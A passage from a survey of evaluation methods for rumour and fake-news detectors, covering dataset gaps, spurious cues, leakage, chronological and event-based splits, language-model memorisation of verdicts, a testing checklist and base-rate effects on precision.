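A dataset can miss much of a rumour's history. In the Twitter events dataset, the translucent-butterfly rumour begins in July 2015 with a post calling the butterfly beautiful, and the next post that Zeng and Gao quote, from October 2015, links to the Snopes article about it. When they searched again, they found that the rumour was on Twitter by February 2013. They also found a post from June 2013 calling the picture fake and one from September 2014 identifying it as an entry in a Photoshop contest.

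A detector tested on the dataset's version would have no sceptical replies to use before the official debunking. After that, it could find the answer in a link. The test would therefore be too hard at first and too easy later, so it wouldn't show how the detector would have performed in 2013.

These gaps come from how researchers gathered the posts. Some searches had a fixed time limit. PHEME's collection began only after journalists noticed an event and alerted the team. The team could still pick up popular early tweets through their later retweets, but might miss less popular ones.

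FakeNewsNet has publication times for only 296 of its 432 fake PolitiFact stories and 167 of the 624 true ones. For the rest, researchers can measure a deadline from the first tweet in the data but not from publication. Some articles had also disappeared. Shu and colleagues looked for archived copies and, when they found none, searched Google for the most closely related article, which may not have been the one PolitiFact checked.

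### How BEARD searches backwards

Zeng and Gao built BEARD to recover as many early posts as possible. For each Snopes article, they did the following:

1. They made a search query from the title and the claim. They then made many variants by substituting synonyms and removing words, while keeping the names of people and places.
2. They looked for the earliest verdict on the claim at Snopes and other fact-checkers, including PolitiFact and FactCheck.org. They excluded all later posts so that the answer wouldn't appear in the data.
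3. Starting from that verdict, they searched Twitter a certain number of days back and then kept going further. They stopped when a round found fewer than 1% as many new posts as the round before.
4. They traced each result to the first post in its conversation. If a language model rated that post as similar enough to the claim, they collected the whole conversation up to the verdict.

The stopping rule can end the search too soon. If one round finds 1,000 posts and the next finds nine, the search stops, even if people also discussed the story two years earlier. The posts quoted about the butterfly include a gap of more than 14 months between June 2013 and September 2014. Zeng and Gao adjusted the length of the rounds by hand so that the search would continue past quiet periods, and found that a threshold lower than 1% brought in more irrelevant posts.

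Searches can't recover deleted posts, which is partly why Zeng and Gao used only claims from the previous six years. A text search of Twitter may also miss posts that share a picture without describing it, and it finds nothing posted elsewhere. The butterfly picture was a contest entry on another website, so even the earliest tweet may have come well after the story began.

BEARD also leaves out most of the claims Snopes covers. Snopes had more than 10,000 claims by the end of 2021, but most had very little exposure on Twitter, and BEARD includes only claims with relevant posts from before the verdict. It records how widely discussed claims begin better than the older datasets do, but testing a detector on it can't show how the detector would handle the many claims that hardly spread.

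### The PHEME shortcut

A BERT model given only the first post of each story was right 83.9% of the time on PHEME, but only 56.5% of the time on BEARD. Labelling every story a non-rumour would score 66.0% and 55.7%, so the first post helped a great deal on PHEME but hardly at all on BEARD. On PHEME, the model did slightly better than HEARD, which also uses the replies.

To find out why, Zeng and Gao looked for words in the first posts that were closely associated with one label. One of their measures was *pointwise mutual information*, which for a word $w$ and a label $y$ is

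$$\text{PMI}(w,y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid w)}{P(y)}$$

PMI is 0 if the label is equally common with and without the word, and it rises as the word becomes a better clue. Cue words were ranked mainly by a measure that also accounts for how common a word is. The top five on PHEME had PMI values of 1.00 for "soldier", 0.79 for "shot", 0.75 for "breaking", 0.74 for "cafe" and 0.66 for "hostages". The highest PMI among the top five on BEARD was 0.51, for "biden".

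"Soldier" fits the 2014 shooting in Ottawa, and "cafe" and "hostages" fit the siege of a Sydney café that December. But recognising the event doesn't fully explain the result, because a program that always gave the most common label for each event would score only 67%, going by the event counts in *Lifelong Evolution*. The other 17 points must come from distinguishing between tweets about the same event, for example by recognising a claim that many of them repeat.

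Some of those differences may be legitimate. "Breaking" could be a fair sign that a claim is unverified, which is what PHEME's labels record. But "cafe" would not help a detector judge posts about a siege somewhere else. Zeng and Gao suggest that the problem arose because journalists chose the posts while looking at a timeline of breaking news, where dramatic words stand out.

### Many posts about one event

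*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) identifies three ways the construction of Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME gives detectors misleading clues.

The first problem is that many posts are about the same event and share a label. Researchers usually take keywords from a claim, search for tweets containing them and give every result the same label. Twitter15 has 80 tweets about Paul Walker's death, all labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. A random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data, so a program can learn to label tweets containing "paul walker" as true. Some tweets appear word for word in both parts. Events with more than five tweets make up over 70% of Twitter15 and Twitter16. Five events make up 96% of the 973 PHEME posts that Wu and Hooi sampled.

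The second is the mixing of sources. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine several older datasets with news from verified accounts, which was added to get equal numbers of each label. In Twitter16, all the tweets from one of these sources are labelled "true". These tweets attracted fewer replies and reposts than the rest and spread for a much shorter time. A propagation-based detector could learn to recognise the source from the shape or timing of its cascades without learning how true stories spread.

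The third is mislabelling. Snopes rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because the picture with it was fabricated. The keyword search also found a tweet linking to a genuine Reuters photograph of MH17, and the tweet received the same "false" label.

Wu and Hooi then split the data by event, so that no event appeared in both training and test data. They tested eight detectors, including Bi-GCN and SMAN, and averaged 20 runs of each. The table gives the range from the worst detector to the best. With four labels that are about equally common, random guessing would score about 25%.

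| Accuracy | Events in both parts | Events in one part only |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0% to 89.2% | 30.5% to 42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7% to 90.2% | 28.8% to 44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3% to 69.2% | 37.3% to 43.4% |

The best accuracy fell by more than half on Twitter15 and Twitter16, and by less on PHEME, where journalists had labelled each tweet separately. These results affect much of what earlier sections reported, because the path classifier, the recursive networks and Bi-GCN all got their best-known Twitter scores on Twitter15 and Twitter16.

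Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. The detectors had to distinguish false claims from unverified ones, but that difference can depend on how much evidence Snopes found, and the posts may give no indication of that.

Wu and Hooi's own detector also uses other posts by the same publisher, and it raised accuracy by an average of about 14% over its best rivals. But their training and test sets, which cover different events, can share publishers. Most publishers in Twitter15 posted stories that all had the same label, so part of the improvement may come from recognising accounts that also appear in the training data.

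### A review of 75 datasets

Thibault and colleagues looked for such problems across the field. They collected 75 datasets and examined 45 of them, 36 of short claims and nine of longer texts.

They first trained a simple classifier on the 40 most common words in each dataset, leaving out words such as "the". If so few words predict the labels well, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. They flagged 12 datasets, including Twitter15 and Twitter16. In another, TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician has the label "false". They did not flag PHEME, although Zeng and Gao found cue words in it, so a dataset can pass this test and still contain shortcuts.

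Thibault and colleagues next gave a classifier only the time of each post. For tweets, they used the first three digits of the ID number, which roughly indicate the posting time. The classifier reached a macro F1 above 80% on both Twitter15 and Twitter16. They call the problem extreme and advise against using either dataset without explicitly addressing it. Three of the datasets of longer texts also had a severe problem with dates, and two more claim datasets had a milder one. Many others contain no dates, so they can't be tested this way.

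GPT-4 scored 66.5% on Twitter15 and 55.8% on Twitter16 when given the text of the claims without web search. A classifier given only the approximate date did better, though GPT-4 had not been trained on either dataset's labels.

The last test was whether anyone could judge the claims at all. For example, nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. Eight experts labelled 1,230 examples from 29 claim datasets, and each found at least half of them impossible to assess without searching for more information. Even with a web search, most of the datasets fell short of the modest standard of 75% checkable claims. Longer texts did better because they contain more context.

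This last result is a serious problem for content-only detectors. If half of the test stories cannot be judged from their text, a high score on those stories must come from shortcuts, luck or memorized facts. The result applies less directly to propagation-based detectors, since replies may supply the missing context.

### Lost posts and closed access

Datasets also shrink. *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection* (2021) describes an attempt to download FakeNewsNet again. PolitiFact had lost 7% of its fake stories and 2% of its true ones. GossipCop had lost 10% of its true stories and none of its fakes. These uneven losses change the proportion of fakes as well as the size of the dataset.

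The versions that Gu and colleagues used in 2026 have 741 PolitiFact articles and 10,350 GossipCop articles, compared with 1,056 and 22,140 in the original. Some articles may have been left out deliberately, but two papers that report results on "GossipCop" may still have tested on quite different stories. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2026) also reports dead links, images that no longer open and missing text in some of the older datasets.

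Replacing the lost data has become much harder. Many Twitter datasets contain only ID numbers, so anyone who wants the posts has to download them again. Twitter ended its free access for researchers in 2023, and Thibault and colleagues couldn't retrieve seven tweet datasets because of X's limits. X's developer terms also restrict what researchers can pass on. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) could not share its raw data, so its published versions contain the timing of every interaction and scrambled account numbers, but no text, profiles or links. Other researchers can use these data to study how fast stories spread, but they can't read the replies or check whether a story was false. The labels come from NewsGuard, a company that rates websites, so they describe the publisher rather than the individual story.

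### Newer cascades

A few collections of real cascades have nevertheless appeared in work from 2025 and 2026. The largest with full reply trees are UTwitter and UWeibo. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) reports about 200,000 popular claims in each, with about 17 million posts on Twitter and 11 million on Weibo. *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025) says the researchers gathered the Twitter part by creating new accounts and following influencers at random. The posts date from 2022 and 2023. None of the claims has a label, so the collections can't be used to measure a detector's accuracy, but networks can learn from them how conversations usually develop.

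*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) rebuilt repost trees on X and measured their depth, breadth and structural virality every 15 minutes, which is often enough to study the first hour. But the researchers had to guess who reposted from whom based on who follows whom, and they couldn't get the necessary data for every post. They also collected most of the reposts afterwards, so they missed deleted ones. Because they were studying the effect of notes, the posts are not a balanced sample of true and false stories.

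Other researchers have stopped using data from X. *MisinfoTeleGraph* (2025) uses the network of German messages on the messaging service Telegram. Some still use old data. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* relies on PHEME and on FibVID, a set of 1,774 repost trees about COVID-19.

A collection of 40.3 million tweets about the 2024 US election gives a better idea of the posts a detector would process on a platform. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the median tweet in the collection had 17 views and no replies, reposts or quotes. Even a tweet in the top 1% for replies might have only 20 replies, whereas the smallest cascade in Twitter16 has 81 posts.

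## Failure on later dates, new topics and new publishers

A working detector has to classify stories that appeared after its training ended. Many are about new events, and some come from websites that didn't exist before. But most published scores come from splitting the data at random, which puts stories from the same month, event and publisher in both the training and test sets. When researchers split the data by date, event or publisher, scores usually fall, sometimes almost to the level of guessing.

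### Overfitting, leakage and distribution shift

A detector *overfits* when it learns chance patterns in its training examples that don't recur in other stories of the same kind. If three fakes in a small training set happen to contain the word "Tuesday", a network may learn to treat "Tuesday" as a sign of a fake. It will then do well on the training stories and worse on others from the same week.

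Twitter15 contains many tweets about Paul Walker's death, so splitting it at random causes leakage. The detector trains on labelled tweets about his death, which no detector could have had when the news first broke.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the stories a detector learned from and those it is later used on. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Weibo. Of the stories that mentioned Donald Trump, 97% of the 29 from 2010 to 2017 were true, compared with 33% of the 144 from 2018. A detector that had learned from the earlier stories to treat his name as a sign of truth would have relied on a pattern that no longer held in 2018.

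A random split reveals overfitting, because the test stories are not in the training data, but it hides leakage and shift. A chronological split, which trains on earlier stories and tests on later ones, removes much of the leakage and includes the shift in the test. If the score falls when a chronological split replaces a random one, the fall alone doesn't show how much is due to reduced leakage and how much to the shift.

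### Random and chronological splits compared

In *It's about Time*, Mu and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on four benchmarks. For the chronological split, they trained on the earliest 70% of posts, chose settings on the next 10%, and tested on the latest 20%. They used three classifiers that read only the source post: a simple method that gives each word or short phrase a weight, BERT, and a similar network for social media or Chinese text (BERTweet or ERNIE). They reduced Twitter15 and Twitter16 to two labels.

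The rumours and non-rumours in Twitter16 and Weibo come from separate periods, so a single cut-off date would leave only one label in the test set. For these two datasets, Mu and colleagues sorted rumours and non-rumours by date separately and tested on the latest fifth of each. The table gives macro F1 in per cent.

| | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights, random | 85.0 | 89.3 | 80.9 | 90.1 |
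| Word weights, chronological | 56.4 | 48.7 | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| BERT, random | 87.9 | 91.5 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| BERT, chronological | 52.9 | 47.2 | 73.7 | 87.5 |
| BERTweet or ERNIE, random | 90.4 | 89.3 | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| BERTweet or ERNIE, chronological | 57.4 | 45.1 | 71.6 | 88.5 |

On Twitter15, BERT got 85 of the 148 later stories right. A program that gave every story the commoner label would have got 96.

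BERT lost less than four points on Weibo. Mu and colleagues suggest that dates matter less in larger datasets, and Weibo and PHEME have thousands of posts while the other two have hundreds. The source of Weibo's non-rumours may also matter. They come from news media, so a network could keep scoring well in later years by recognising the style of news accounts, without being any better at spotting falsehoods.

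### Near-copies

People repost rumours with small changes, so a random split can put one version in the training set and another in the test set. To find such pairs, Mu and colleagues used the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "the driver who died" to "the driver that died" takes three edits. They counted a test post as a near-copy if it was within a distance of 20 of a training post, which usually means two or three words differ.

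The last three rows of the table follow from their counts of BERT's right and wrong answers.

| | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies in the chronological test set | 2% | 7% | 3% | 4% |
| Near-copies in the random test set | 23% | 30% | 16% | 14% |
| Accuracy, random split | 91.9% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy, random split, near-copies left out | 89.5% | 93.0% | 86.1% | 92.4% |
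| Accuracy, chronological split | 57.4% | 58.5% | 74.1% | 89.4% |

BERT labelled nearly all of the near-copies correctly, including all 35 on Twitter15. But leaving them out lowers its accuracy by less than three points on every dataset, while changing the split lowers it by more than 34 points on Twitter15. Most of that loss must have another cause, such as tweets that describe the same event in different words, so deleting duplicates is not enough to make a random split fair.

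### Do replies and profiles hold up better?

All of those classifiers used only text, which changes with the news. The way people react to a false story might change less. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, using detectors that also take in account profiles, comments or the reply tree. They removed the source post from some detectors' input to see how well those detectors worked with the remaining inputs.

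The table gives accuracy. Twitter15 has all four labels here, so random guesses scored 24%, compared with 49% on Weibo.

| | Random split | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15, Bi-GCN | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| Twitter15, BERT on the source post | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Twitter15, profiles only | 38.3% | 37.5% | 36.1% |
| Weibo, Bi-GCN | 89.2% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
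| Weibo, BERT on the source post | 91.8% | 88.9% | 80.9% |
| Weibo, profiles only | 88.7% | 93.6% | 68.3% |
| Weibo, comments only | 92.9% | 93.8% | 73.0% |

Bi-GCN, the graph network that passes messages up and down the reply tree, lost half of its accuracy on Twitter15 when it was tested on later stories instead of a random split. Its lead over BERT fell from 22 points to five.

On Twitter15, a classifier using only profiles did almost as well on later stories, but its score of 38% was not far above guessing. This doesn't show how Liu and Wu's path classifier would do, because that detector uses the profiles of up to 40 sharers in order and the test used a much simpler classifier. On Weibo, profiles alone reached 94% on later stories, probably again because the non-rumours come from mainstream media accounts, which tend to have many followers and a verified badge.

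The comments-only result is more encouraging, since a network that was not given the source post still classified 94% of the later Weibo stories correctly. Mu and colleagues found words such as "false", "really?" and "truth" in the comments under rumours, and more talk of daily life under the media posts. But the network had the comments from finished discussions, an average of 804 per story, while an early detector would have only the first few. Some of the comments may also repeat an official debunking.

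The same study measured what proportion of all the distinct words in the training and test posts appear in both. On Twitter15 the proportion was 19.6% with a random split and 11.2% with a chronological one. Across datasets and splits, this proportion had a correlation of 0.865 with accuracy. Some of that correlation comes from differences between the datasets, because the Weibo sets have more shared words and also an easier task, with only two labels.

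Detectors sometimes do better when trained on newer stories and tested on older ones than the other way round. On the Weibo20 dataset, BERT scored 89.8% when trained on the newer stories and 73.8% when trained on the older ones. Mu and colleagues think that detectors learn recurring rumours, so a network trained on the latest version can recognise an earlier one. This would not help an early detector with a rumour that is appearing for the first time.

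### Links from the future

Splitting the articles by date doesn't remove every leak. Some detectors link two articles whenever the same user has shared both, on the theory that people who share one fake tend to share others. Let $E$ be a table with a row for each user and a column for each article, where each entry counts that user's shares. The strength of every link is then in the table

$$A = E^{\top}E$$

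If one user shared two articles once each, and another shared the first article twice and the second once, the link between the articles has a strength of $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$.

Researchers usually build this network once, from the whole dataset. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Fake News Detection* that the detector then trains on links that users created after the training period. They rebuilt the network separately for training and testing, using only the shares made by each cut-off date. They also split the articles by date. Four existing detectors lost up to 8.6 points of F1 on PolitiFact and GossipCop.

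This loss is much smaller than Bi-GCN's on Twitter15, and information about sharers still helped. UPFD, which uses each sharer's past posts, had an F1 of 82.1 on PolitiFact and 77.8 on GossipCop, compared with 81.7 and 69.1 for BERT. However, the test network includes every share up to the end of the test period, so most articles had far more than an hour to gather links.

### New topics

A chronological split doesn't guarantee new topics, because a long-running event can fall on both sides of the cut-off. Researchers avoid this with *leave-one-event-out* testing, in which they train a detector on every event except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each event. In PHEME, a detector tested on the Ottawa shooting is trained only on other events, such as the Ferguson unrest and the Charlie Hebdo attack.

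On this test, Mu and colleagues got a macro F1 of 70.7 from BERT, 71.4 from BERTweet and 63.2 from word weights. BERT scored 14 points lower than with a random split and three points lower than with a chronological one. PHEME's cue words, some tied to a single event, help explain the drop.

On Twitter15, Bi-GCN scored 41.5% on later stories. This is close to 42.8%, the best score in Wu and Hooi's test, which kept training and test events separate but ignored dates. Most of the drop in performance on Twitter15 may therefore come from new events, and little from the passage of time.

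Leave-one-event-out testing has two weaknesses. It can train a detector on later events and test it on earlier ones, and it is impractical for a dataset with hundreds of small events. With such a dataset, researchers can divide the events into groups and hold out one group at a time.

### New publishers

Many news datasets label each article by the rating of its whole website, so even accurate articles from a site rated unreliable count as unreliable. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Daily Mail article about the politician Roy Moore suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The lawsuit was real and the BBC's coverage was very similar, but the article's label is "unreliable".

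When each article takes its label from its site, a network can get the answer right by recognising the site. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues first split the articles of a 2018 collection called NELA at random, then split them so that no site appeared in both training and evaluation data. They also shuffled the labels among the sites and repeated the random split. Because a shuffled label has nothing to do with a site's reliability, a network can predict it only by recognising the site.

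| Accuracy on articles | Random split | New sites only | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights, headline | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

RoBERTa did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, which shows that it can identify the sites from their articles. Its drop of more than 16 points on new sites suggests that it also relied on recognizing sites when the labels were real.

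The 80.4% is an average of five runs with different sites held out, so it is a poor guide to any single case. The best run scored over 90% and the worst below 60%, on a test where guessing gets 50%. RoBERTa did better on new sites that resembled training sites with the same label. It did worse on sites with fewer than 100 articles, and a site like The Daily, which invented the Bondi hero, would have only a few on its first day.

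Performance also varied by topic. The headlines RoBERTa got right were often about sport, while its errors were more often about politics. Publication date seemed to matter less, as networks trained on articles from 2018 showed no clear decline over the twelve months of 2019, perhaps because the same sites were still publishing in the same style.

A detector that relies on publishers can also be unfair to them. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, found signs that classifiers were biased against credible news sites that were small or leaned conservative. Average accuracy hides this kind of error if most test articles come from large outlets. Bozarth and Budak also found that results varied considerably with the dataset, the type of test, the measure, outside events and the topic of the article.

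### Making detectors ignore the event

One remedy is to stop a network from learning which event a story is about. EANN, short for event adversarial neural networks, has one part that turns a story into a list of numbers and two parts that use the list. A fake-news classifier predicts whether the story is false, and an event classifier tries to tell which event it concerns. Training adjusts the first part to minimise

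$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fake}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{event}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for that classifier's errors and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Because of the minus sign, the list of numbers has to be useful for spotting fakes and useless for naming the event. "Paul Walker" gives the event away, so training pushes the network to drop it.

Zhu and colleagues tested a text-only version of EANN on later stories, using the year of publication in place of the event. Its macro F1 was 71.6 on Weibo and 79.3 on GossipCop, compared with 71.7 and 77.3 for an ordinary recurrent network. The two systems process text differently, so the two-point lead on GossipCop may be unrelated to the event classifier.

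### Removing reliance on names

Zhu and colleagues designed their own remedy, ENDEF, for names whose associations change, as Trump's did. During training, one network reads the whole story and gives a score $r_P$, while another sees only the names of people, places and organisations in it and gives a score $r_E$. The combined probability that the story is fake is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(0.8\,r_P + 0.2\,r_E\big)$$

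where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Since the second network already accounts for what the names predict, the first has less reason to learn it. Once training is over, ENDEF discards the second network and uses $\sigma(r_P)$ alone.

Suppose a fake story about Trump gets $r_P = 0.5$ from its wording and $r_E = -3$ from his name. The combined score is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, which gives a 0.45 probability that the story is fake and the verdict "true". The wording score alone gives a probability of 0.62 and the verdict "fake".

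The table gives macro F1 for stories from 2018, after training on earlier ones. MDFEND combines several specialised networks.

| | Weibo | Weibo, with ENDEF | GossipCop | GossipCop, with ENDEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 71.7 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| EANN | 71.6 | 73.7 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| MDFEND | 70.5 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| BERT | 76.0 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| BERT with emotion features | 75.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 80.1 |

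ENDEF improved every detector, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The gains were mostly larger on Weibo, whose posts are much shorter than GossipCop's articles and so offer less evidence apart from the names. ENDEF also raised all five detectors' macro F1 on ten months of 2021 data from a working Chinese system, by 0.6% to 2.6% of their previous scores. These gains are small compared with the losses that new dates and events can cause.

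### Using early sharers

Kim and colleagues looked for a pattern in how news spreads that stays the same over time. They found that people who share an article soon after publication (within 30 minutes in the PolitiFact data and five minutes in the GossipCop data) are more likely to share only fake news or only true news. Late shares are therefore more likely to link a fake story to a true one.

The DAWN detector sorts the shares behind each link into four groups, by whether the share was early and whether the user usually shares early. A small network uses the four counts to calculate a new strength for the link, and a graph network then classifies the articles. Under the stricter test, DAWN had an F1 of 89.8 on PolitiFact and 93.0 on GossipCop, compared with 84.7 and 85.7 for the best rival.

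These gains are larger than ENDEF's, but the GossipCop result may partly reflect who published the stories. All the true stories in GossipCop come from E! Online, and its regular readers probably share many of them, which would link the true stories to one another. Before any adjustment, 93% of the total link strength on GossipCop joined stories with the same label, compared with 72% on PolitiFact. DAWN uses late shares as well as early ones, so its scores don't measure how well it would detect fake news at an early deadline.

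### Keeping up with the news

ENDEF loses some useful information, because a name can be a good clue for a while. In 2018, for example, a Weibo story about Trump was more likely to be false. The alternative is to keep the detector up to date.

*Learn over Past, Evolve for Future* (Hu et al., 2023) forecasts how common each topic will be in the coming period and uses the forecast to guide training. If exam rumours return every summer, for example, the detector can give past exam stories more weight as summer approaches. Hu et al. report better results than other methods on data split by date. Such forecasts can't help with a sudden event such as the Bondi attack.

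*Continual learning* updates a detector whenever new labelled stories arrive, instead of training it once. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the words, topics and meaning of text drift steadily in three large collections, and that language models do best on text from close to their training period, so regular updates should help. But the updates have to wait for fact-checkers, so the detector is always trained on stories that have already finished spreading. Frequent updates can also make a network worse at recognising older patterns, which is a problem when old rumours return. Developers usually mix some earlier stories into each update to prevent this.

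### Language models that already know the verdict

A language model trained after a story was debunked may have had the debunking in its training data. If it labels the story correctly, it may be relying on that text, which no detector could have used before it was published. Mu and colleagues raised this concern even about BERT, which is newer than all four of their benchmarks.

The date of the test stories matters more for recent detectors that use large models without further training. Zeng and colleagues tested their early-detection agent with GPT-4o mini on datasets that include BEARD. The model's knowledge runs to October 2023 and BEARD's last story dates from January 2021, so all of BEARD's verdicts could have been in the model's training data. The agent still scored poorly on BEARD when given only the first post, so a model doesn't necessarily use verdicts it may have been trained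 on. AVOID's simulated readers should be checked for the same overlap between training data and test stories.

Only stories that appeared after a model's release are sure to be new to it. The developer's stated knowledge cutoff isn't a safe limit. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), which is about a physics exam, explains that this date usually describes the first and largest stage of training. Developers may add newer material in later stages. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, so the model may have seen stories from the year in between.

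Even a new claim may repeat old information. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025 and tested what six language models already knew about them:

1. The model writes a fact-check of the claim from memory, without searching the web.
2. Another model lists the pieces of evidence in that text and in the human fact-check.
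3. A program pairs up the most similar pieces and adds their similarity scores. It divides the total by the number of pieces in the human version.
4. If the result passes a threshold, the claim counts as potentially known to the model.

If a human fact-check has four pieces of evidence and the model reproduces three of them with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is $(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/4 = 0.6$. That was the threshold for the two measures based on meaning. The researchers also used a measure based on wording and required a claim to pass all three.

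Between 17% and 29% of the claims passed, depending on the model. One was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028, which a model could reject from his year of birth and the minimum age for senators.

He and colleagues then gave the models web search and compared their verdicts on the two groups of claims. All six models did better on the claims potentially within their knowledge. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, with a macro F1 of 61.2 on those claims and 49.9 on the others. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be due to chance. On 154 claims that passed none of the thresholds for any model, no model reached a macro F1 of 56.

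Some of this arguably shouldn't count as leakage. A detector in live use would also have access to Barron Trump's age and could legitimately use it. Recalling a verdict on a 2016 rumour is different, because the verdict didn't exist when the rumour began. The claims that models can answer from memory may also just be easier. He and colleagues report the two groups separately, which avoids having to settle the question.

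### Changing the names and the date

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, use a different test for recall. They replace the names in a claim and its evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and leave the rest of the story unchanged. A model that bases its verdict on the evidence should give the same verdict as before. They multiply the drop in the score by the share of verdicts that changed, then by 100. If accuracy falls from 80% to 74% and 15% of verdicts change, the result is $0.06 \times 0.15 \times 100 = 0.9$. A high figure suggests that the model relies on memorised information about the names. But the test could also penalise a model for using legitimate background knowledge, which it can't apply to an invented name.

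LiveFact is designed to add new stories every month. The first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. Models judge each claim using only the evidence available by a set date, which is three days before the event made headlines, the day itself or three days later. In one version of the test, "ambiguous" is the right answer whenever a human couldn't yet decide.

Three days before the event, "ambiguous" was the correct answer for 84% of the claims. None of the 18 models in the main comparison was as accurate at that stage as a program that always answered "ambiguous", although the best came within two percentage points. Some models kept answering "real" or "fake" without enough evidence, which would be a serious fault in an early detector. By the day of the headline, the best models were right about 80% of the time, and three more days of evidence added only about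 two points.

LiveFact measures time in days, so it can't show what a model would do in the first hour. A language model wrote its claims, which people then checked, and the claims have no replies or reposts. A similar monthly collection of real rumours, with their early cascades, would be a better test for the detectors described in earlier sections.

### A checklist for a sound test

1. Fix the detection deadline and remove everything that came after it, including later replies, updated profiles, new links between users and recent web pages.
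2. Train on earlier stories and test on later ones. Choose the detector's settings on stories from between the two periods, and report the random-split score alongside so that readers can see the difference.
3. Keep all posts about one event on the same side of the split. Removing near-copies is useful but doesn't replace this step.
4. Hold out whole publishers and source accounts, try several different divisions, and report the worst result as well as the average.
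5. Shuffle the labels among publishers and train again. If the score stays high, the detector can recognise publishers, and its original score needs a test on new ones.
6. Compare the detector with very simple programs, such as one that always gives the commonest label, one that uses only the date and one that weights single words. For a propagation-based detector, include a good text classifier that reads only the source post.
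7. Test on a second dataset without retraining. Mu and colleagues suggest training on Twitter15 and testing on Twitter16, after removing any rumours that appear in both.
8. If the detector uses a language model, include stories that appeared after the model's release. Check what the model can say about each story from memory, and give separate scores for the stories it seems to know.
9. Break the results down by label, topic and size of publisher, and look at which true stories the detector wrongly flags.

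## From benchmark accuracy to useful warnings

A detector can pass every test on that checklist and still be of little use on a platform. In most benchmarks, between a quarter and half of the stories are fake. On a platform the share is probably much lower, so even a small error rate on true stories can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings.

### False alarms when fakes are rare

The *base rate* is the share of stories in the stream that are fake. Suppose a platform has a million new stories, 1% of them fake, and a detector that correctly classifies 90% of the fake stories and 90% of the real ones.

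| | Fake | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,000 | 108,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 891,000 | 892,000 |

If a detector correctly classifies 90% of real news and 90% of fake news, nine in ten of its alarms will be right on a test set with equal numbers of each. On a platform where only 1% of items are fake, one alarm in twelve will be right. The detector's accuracy is still 90% on the platform, where a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

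If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate (the share of true stories that the detector flags), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half the alarms to be right, the detector can flag only 9,000 of the 990,000 true stories, a false-alarm rate of 0.91%. Its current rate is 10%. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 10,000 fakes would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.2%.

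Small test sets can't measure such a low false-alarm rate. A detector with no false alarms on 100 true stories could plausibly have a rate of 3%, and at that rate more than three-quarters of its alarms on the platform would be wrong.

The real base rate is also uncertain. *SoK: Machine Learning for Misinformation Detection* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) cites work by Bozarth and colleagues on a collection of 2016 election news. The share that counted as misinformation ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which website's ratings the researchers used. The detector in the example would have a precision of 16% at a base rate of 2% and 86% at a base rate of 40%.

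### Calibrated probabilities

If a detector is *calibrated*, 80% of the stories to which it gives an 80% chance of being fake will be fake. But a detector calibrated on a balanced benchmark will overestimate the danger on a platform where fakes are rare. If only the base rate has changed, one can correct for this by using odds. For a benchmark that is half fake,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_b}{1-p_b} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

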